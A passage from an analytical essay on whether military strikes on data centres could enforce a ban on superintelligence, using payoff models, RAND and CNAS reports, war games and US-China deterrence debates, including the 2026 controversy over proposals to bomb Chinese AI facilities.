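The model's author expects power shortages and limits on chip production to slow this growth eventually. If growth slows sooner than the forecast assumes, attacks will cause longer delays.

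Better software also shortens the delay. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a country left with a tenth of its chips could, after about two years, do as much as it once did with all of them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Both figures fall within the model's range. But a country with few chips can run few experiments, so its software may improve more slowly, and the model's results depend on how much a shortage of chips slows software progress.

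The model also assumes that the country keeps building whatever it costs, though the author acknowledges that private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy keeps destroying. The Gulf offers some early evidence. By September 2026 the Emirates were reportedly reviewing their plans for a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that insurance had become more expensive. Yet the Modern War Institute reports that investors were still backing large projects in Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its future could pay for the rebuilding itself. A less convinced government might give up after a modest attack, so strikes could achieve much more against it than the model predicts.

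An error that favours the attacker is harder to correct. The model starts with the share of computing power destroyed, but a punisher that planned to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's chips might destroy far fewer and not find out for weeks. Yandex says that none of its supercomputers was damaged when Ukraine hit the sites that housed them. The author also considers only attacks on computing power. Sabotage of software or the loss of key researchers could delay a project in ways that new chips would not fix.

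The share of the harm that a strike averts, d, depends on how the delay is used as well as on how long it lasts. If a country resumes after two years and builds the same dangerous system, the strike has averted very little. To be valuable, the delay must be used, for instance to negotiate inspections or to learn how to control the technology. The author doubts that it would be used well, because the country under attack would probably move its work into guarded military sites, trust the attacker less and give safety a lower priority. The author therefore thinks it would be very risky to rely on bombing to hold off superintelligence indefinitely, and wants more research into milder forms of sabotage.

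### When to strike

An early attack on chip production denies a project most of the computing power it would have used, while a late one leaves it with nearly all the chips it needs. But early in the race, no AI system exists that would persuade a sceptical government to risk a war, and the factories are still making chips for everyone.

The punisher's rule shows the difficulty once it includes the loss from hitting an innocent country. With V = 100, c = 5, e = 0.01, W = 400 and F = 30, the strike and the risk of war together lower the punisher's payoff by 9. The values of d and p, the probability that the country is building a prohibited system, are again only illustrative.

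| Timing | Harm averted, d | Probability of guilt, p | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.40 | 24 | 27 | Wait |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.80 | 24 | 15 | Strike |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 10.5 | Too late |

A government that follows this rule acts only in the middle period, and it may not recognise that period until it is over. If the evidence improves slowly while the project moves quickly, there may be no middle period. Inspectors can help by raising p early, when a strike, or the threat of one, would still achieve a lot. Inspections might also clear an innocent country.

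### A country with one cluster

The model describes two countries with dozens of large sites and access to new chips. Supporters of a ban more often have in mind a defector with one or two clusters and no chip industry. After a strike, that country would have too few surviving chips to make up for the loss by pooling them. If the ban's members also refused to sell it new ones, g would be close to 1 and recovery could take many years.

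In the earlier example, the country that says it is running a weather service has four months of training left. A strike destroys 90 per cent of its chips, but the developers have a saved copy of the unfinished model. With a tenth of the chips, the remaining work would take 40 months. If the developers could also apply efficiency gains during training, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, they would finish in about 17 months. The draft treaties' limits on AI research would lengthen that time by leaving them fewer outside discoveries to use.

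Russia is an imperfect guide to such a country. It cannot easily buy Nvidia's best chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected it to have trouble replacing the older A100s in Yandex's supercomputers. But it is large and has several other cloud companies, three of which agreed to help Yandex's customers. A smaller defector would have fewer companies to turn to, but it could still smuggle chips, rent them abroad under another name, or send its researchers and their saved model to a friendlier country.

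### Protecting what a strike would destroy

A state can harden its data centres with reinforced walls, underground halls, jamming equipment and air defences. Brookings warns that these measures are costly and may not reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or protect the external power supply. A great power might accept the expense for a few of its most important sites, but a smaller defector would have less money and probably less time to build such defences.

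Dispersal is cheaper, and Yandex began it within weeks. The company said it would spread its three supercomputers over different sites, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that it has also opened new cloud facilities at secret locations. Yandex could separate the supercomputers easily because they already worked independently. But the chips in a single large training run have to exchange results constantly, so spreading them over distant sites slows the work unless developers find ways to reduce that communication.

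Secret sites would also undermine a ban. Both draft treaties require members to declare all their clusters except the smallest, but a country that has seen Yandex's data centres burn may not want to give rivals a list of its own sites. An intelligence agency could mistake a country that hid its machines only to protect them from drones for one that was hiding a prohibited project. Members might be more willing to declare their sites if the treaty kept the list confidential and banned attacks on sites that inspectors had approved.

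Keeping copies elsewhere is a cheaper way to protect a developer's work than either method. AWS and Yandex permanently lost data mainly where customers had no usable copy elsewhere, and an AI developer is unlikely to make that mistake. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes, which fits on a portable disk. A country could also steal such a disk from a foreign laboratory and skip most of the training. Bombing that country's data centres would then destroy little of the work that went into the model.

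A defector that had finished building its system would still need chips to run it. With a few hundred surviving chips, it could run far fewer copies than with a hundred thousand, so destroying its data centres might limit what the system could do at first. To maintain that limit, the attacker would have to keep the defector from getting more chips and stop anyone else who already had chips from obtaining a copy of the system.

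## When the defector is the United States or China

Destroying a few data centres might end a small country's project, but the United States and China could rebuild theirs and answer the attack with nuclear weapons. They are also the two countries best able to build prohibited AI. If one of them broke a ban, the other would be the most likely to punish it, and would have to decide whether its rival's superintelligence was more dangerous than a war between nuclear powers.

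The United States is better placed to attack than China is. American bombers and missiles can reach targets in China with conventional warheads, while China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. China could instead sabotage American AI projects or attack the Taiwanese factories that make their chips. Losing those factories would probably delay American AI for longer than losing existing data centres, but attacking the factories could start the war over Taiwan that both governments have so far avoided.

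### The case that a rival would strike

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the American argument for racing China to superintelligence. In November 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level general AI. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that Americans who accept both should expect Chinese leaders to accept them too, which would give those leaders a strong reason to attack.

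On this argument, the advantage has to arrive suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual one by building their own AI. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. A Chinese government that expected such a leap would think it could act only until the project was finished. It would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

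Attacking the United States could bring about the destruction that China feared, but Katzke and Futerman argue that Chinese leaders might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. These leaders would know that Americans also wanted to avoid a nuclear exchange. A risk of nuclear retaliation might then seem better to them than permanent insecurity.

Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might leave the project alone if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. They think a project of the necessary size would be nearly impossible to hide. If a rival expects to win, the race must be close, and the United States could lose it.

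The punisher's rule shows how strongly a government would have to believe in the danger. Let L be the loss it would suffer if its rival gained lasting dominance, and s the probability it gives to that outcome, so that the expected harm V is s·L. It then strikes if

s > (c + e·W) / (d·L)

Suppose its leaders think domination would be as bad as a nuclear war, so L and W are both 4,000, and c is still 5.

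| Chance of major war e | Belief needed if a strike averts 30% of the harm | Belief needed if it averts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 34% | Never strikes |
| 0.20 | 67% | Never strikes |

These leaders would accept a one in ten chance of nuclear war if they thought the chance of domination was slightly higher than one in three. They could do so without being reckless or irrational if they believed that losing the race was as bad as losing their cities.

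In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine whether a state would attack a rival to stop it from getting artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, or to keep its own monopoly on AGI. They think war is unlikely in either case, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. One reason may be that a state with the only AGI would be attacking from a stronger position than a state without it.

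If they are right, a punisher that holds back may still face war. A defector that finished first might attack the laboratories of any country catching up, including those that had kept to the ban until then. A government that expects this should add the later war to V, which makes an early strike look better.

### The case that it would hold back

Fearon denies that advanced AI could deliver the advantage that *The Manhattan Trap* assumes. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike is too complex to trust and that nobody could test it in realistic conditions. The defender could also make the strike harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its systems from outside networks, or finding other ways to deliver a warhead. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 30 would remain,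 and no American president could be sure of stopping them all.

On this view, China could fall far behind in AI and still be safe from invasion. That changes L more than s. If Chinese leaders thought an American lead would be a tenth as bad as nuclear war, L would be 400. With a 1 per cent risk of war and a strike that prevents 30 per cent of the harm, they would attack only if they thought such a lead was at least about 38 per cent likely. At a 5 per cent risk of war, they would not attack even if they were certain of it.

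Even the advantage in a conventional war may be smaller than it looks. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies at war adapt to each other so quickly that even a perfect intelligence would seldom win easily. The country that got AGI first would still have to turn good plans into weapons and trained troops while its rival worked on countermeasures.

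The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Soviet leaders demanded that the Americans confine it to laboratories. Reagan refused, but the Soviets did not attack the programme. Their scientists thought they could overcome such a defence cheaply, with decoys and additional missiles. Fearon expects a state facing AGI to respond in much the same way. But a working defence was also many years away, so the Soviet government never had to decide whether to attack before it was too late.

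Soviet history also shows a gap in Fearon's argument. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up, but they did not keep the Communist Party in power. Chinese leaders may worry less about an invasion than about a slow loss of wealth and authority. Delaney counts either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power as near-total disempowerment. Nuclear weapons cannot prevent economic decline, but a strike that risks nuclear war is a poor response to it, because it could bring down the regime much sooner.

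A country that is behind can also follow the leading country and copy its work. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, and they have learned a great deal from foreign research. A government that expects to have a similar system within a year need not choose between war and submission, and bombing the leading country would destroy some of what it hoped to copy.

Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues gave their own answer in the title of a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*. The most dangerous exception to that "probably" is a government that believes what Fearon denies.

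### What leaders would have to believe

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion follows if superintelligence brings a sudden and decisive advantage, and Fearon's follows if it does not. Nobody can settle that question yet, and a government may have to act before anyone does. Mueller therefore puts more weight on what leaders expect than on what the technology can do. The RAND paper on preventive attack similarly finds that the risk of such an attack is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if these come quickly and last, according to the AI newsletter Import AI, which quotes the paper.

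A government has a reason to strike now only if its rival's advantage is both large and sudden. A large advantage that builds up over twenty years leaves time to copy it, bargain or find countermeasures, and a small one is not worth a war even if it appears overnight. The rate of progress matters more than the date on which anyone reaches a milestone because, as Delaney points out, the gap between the two countries is what counts. If AI ability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

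The lead also has to last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a way to distinguish temporary gains from self-reinforcing leads. An AI that speeds up the design of its successor could keep widening the gap. But a rival can safely wait if it sees that the lead is temporary because competitors can imitate the AI within months.

Burdette and Demelash suggest that uncertainty about how large or how near the danger is might make the pressure to strike especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Caution probably prevails in ordinary times, when a president who doubts the forecasts can ask for another report. Doubt is less likely to restrain leaders in a crisis, when advisers warn that next month will be too late.

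Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when each government has to guess what the other has built, so a quicker and more open race might be safer (Kreps et al.). Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety, and that a state which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

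Brundage's worry supports a ban, but Kreps's is a problem for one, because a successful ban would keep the world in the murky period for decades. Every government would wonder whether another was about to leave the ban. Unless regular inspections removed much of that doubt, the ban would prolong the conditions in which a mistaken strike is most likely.

Import AI concludes from the RAND paper that policymakers need to know how powerful AI may become, but that those who are convinced of its power may be more willing to attack. Supporters of a ban have the same problem. They want leaders to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because that belief would discourage building it. But a leader who accepts that it would be immensely powerful, and not that it would be uncontrollable, has more reason to build it and to bomb a rival who tries.

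### Evidence from games and models

No government has faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to role-play it. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, players typically form four teams representing technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Its developers drew their conclusions from 43 games they ran over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The developers also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

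These games show that ordinary players can talk themselves into an attack, but they don't establish how often this happens. The conclusions rest on the memories of facilitators, who are more likely to remember a war than uneventful trade talks. Players also lose nothing if their cities are destroyed, and because they know the game is about AI, they probably take AI's power more seriously than a busy president would.

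RAND's exercises resemble a real decision more closely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Day After AGI series, in which participants face an acute crisis for American security that also marks a step towards transformative AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. The exercises are meant to find out how the United States should prepare, so they expose gaps in American planning better than they predict what China would do.

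Philip Root (2026), also writing for RAND, uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to model a race between the United States and China. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma, each country chooses once and does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The players in the war games that Abecassis described behaved in much the same way.

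Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish betrayal. A likely explanation is that a country that expects to win the race outright doesn't fear punishment in a later round. The conditions for cooperation appear only in the last version, where AI also creates growing dangers for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

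Katzke and Futerman reach a more hopeful result by assuming those dangers from the start. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather both held back than win a race, but will race if it expects the other to. The illustrative payoffs below show how small the difference can be.

| A government's choice | Payoff if its rival cooperates | Payoff if its rival competes |
|---|---|---|
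| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Compete, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Compete, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, competing always yields one unit more than cooperating. In the trust dilemma, cooperating is worth 4p and competing is worth 3p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival cooperates, so a government cooperates if p is above 50 per cent.

The payoff for competing alone can fall from 5 to 3 because leaders fear the technology or expect punishment. If punishment lowered it to 1, a government would cooperate if it thought its rival was more than 25 per cent likely to cooperate too. Even an uncertain threat against a great power could therefore be useful, provided the two governments already had some reason to trust each other.

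Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to provide that trust. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked. Vaynman and Volpe think AI in general meets neither condition. A limit on the size of training runs would make Katzke and Futerman's assumption more realistic, but only at sites that inspectors know about.

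Root's players sabotage each other, and Katzke and Futerman's cooperate, because of the payoffs in each model, so neither result is a forecast. In another RAND model, a government's decision to speed up depends explicitly on the benefits it sees in being first and the risks it sees in AI.

### The CNAS report of August 2026

The idea of bombing Chinese data centres became a public controversy in September 2026, after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is near or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and works through four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it.

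His formal recommendation about intervention is modest. He wants officials to rehearse when and how they might step in to keep China from getting AGI. He also recommends talking to China about AI, tracking its progress more closely, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

In the body of the report, Stokes discusses what a country that has fallen behind could do, including sabotage and cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also includes military strikes on data centres, even before China has AGI. But he calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*).

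At an online event on 3 September, Stokes went further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was asking the government to plan for an attack but did not call for one. He compared this planning with the way earlier officials had learned about nuclear weapons and reasoned from the science to the policy.

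Much of the coverage blurred that distinction. Wilkins opened by describing the idea as simply to bomb China's data centres "to smithereens". *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented an option as a proposal and described the "recommendation" as widely criticised. Stokes had still listed preventive strikes as an option, so the critics had something real to object to. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres over how China might use them in future.

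Chinese commentators reacted within days. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) quoted Hartung's charge of recklessness in its headline. Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not government policy, but argued that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile. Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), which featured the Shanghai AI researcher Peng Jiahao, attributed the idea to American desperation.

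The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. He wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). China should then hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal. Hu said he did not want a war, and that only the prospect of extremely severe consequences would deter one.

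Hu does not speak for the Chinese government and risked nothing by making the threat, so it is weak evidence of what China would do. It is better evidence of the pressure Chinese leaders would face. If they answered an open attack on the mainland with only a protest note, they would have to explain themselves to a public that had been told to expect much more. Katzke and Futerman's argument about hoping for a limited war also applies to American leaders, and reactions like Hu's are a reason to doubt it in both cases.

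Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike, and an American president who accepted it would have little reason to order one. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country might fail to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He adds that AGI may emerge gradually and unobserved, in which case nobody would know when to intervene. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it does Silicon Valley's.

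More importantly, the United States in this scenario would be attacking to keep China from getting AGI first while American companies kept trying to build it, which is not enforcement of a ban. There would be no shared rule that China could follow to make itself safe. Under a ban, Chinese leaders would be more likely to believe that an American threat was aimed at prohibited AI if the United States had stopped its own work. Otherwise, they would reasonably see the threat as a bid for the dominance they feared.

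Xi's visit to Washington went ahead later in September despite the dispute. He and Trump had agreed in May to open a channel for talks on AI.

### Surviving a rival's AI instead of stopping it

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into three groups. According to the editors, Kreps and colleagues, a state can protect its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival with openness and shared technology. AGI Rideout, the strategy Mueller later proposed with David Frelinger, relies mainly on protection. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they say explicitly that it is not a strategy for winning or slowing the AI race.

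Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for attacks on power grids and other essential services. Mazarr compares this with the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first.

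Both plans assume that AI development continues, so neither could be added to a ban unchanged. But governments could adopt parts of them, and the effect on enforcement would depend on what those parts protected.

Hardened and scattered data centres would weaken enforcement. Suppose they cut the share of the harm that a strike averts from 30 to 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk of war, the punisher in the earlier table would attack only if it thought domination at least 51 per cent likely, up from 17 per cent. The defector would also have less to fear. If the project is worth 100 and a strike is certain and does 20 units of other damage, racing is worth −10 to the defector when the strike removes 90 per cent of the gain, and 70 when it removes only 10 per cent.

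Protecting everything else has a more mixed effect. A country with secure nuclear forces, spare transformers for its power grid and good defences against cyberattack would suffer less from a rival's AI, so V would fall. Its leaders would be less likely to bomb a real weather service in a panic, but also less likely to punish a real violation. They might be wrong to feel so safe, because these protections would not save anyone if the ban's supporters are right about uncontrolled superintelligence.

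Governments that cannot rely on punishing a nuclear-armed cheat have more reason to make sure they could survive its cheating. The same resilience would make it easier to comply with a ban. In the trust dilemma, a government that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of zero. If resilience raised that payoff to 0.5, the government would cooperate once it thought its rival was more than 33 per cent likely to cooperate, rather than more than 50 per cent.

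Mutual restraint could also be compatible with a ban if the promise not to attack covered only data centres that inspectors had approved. A hidden site would then have no protection. Mazarr, however, recommends concealing and dispersing parts of the AI industry. If two governments followed his advice, each would be hiding the evidence the other needed to trust it.
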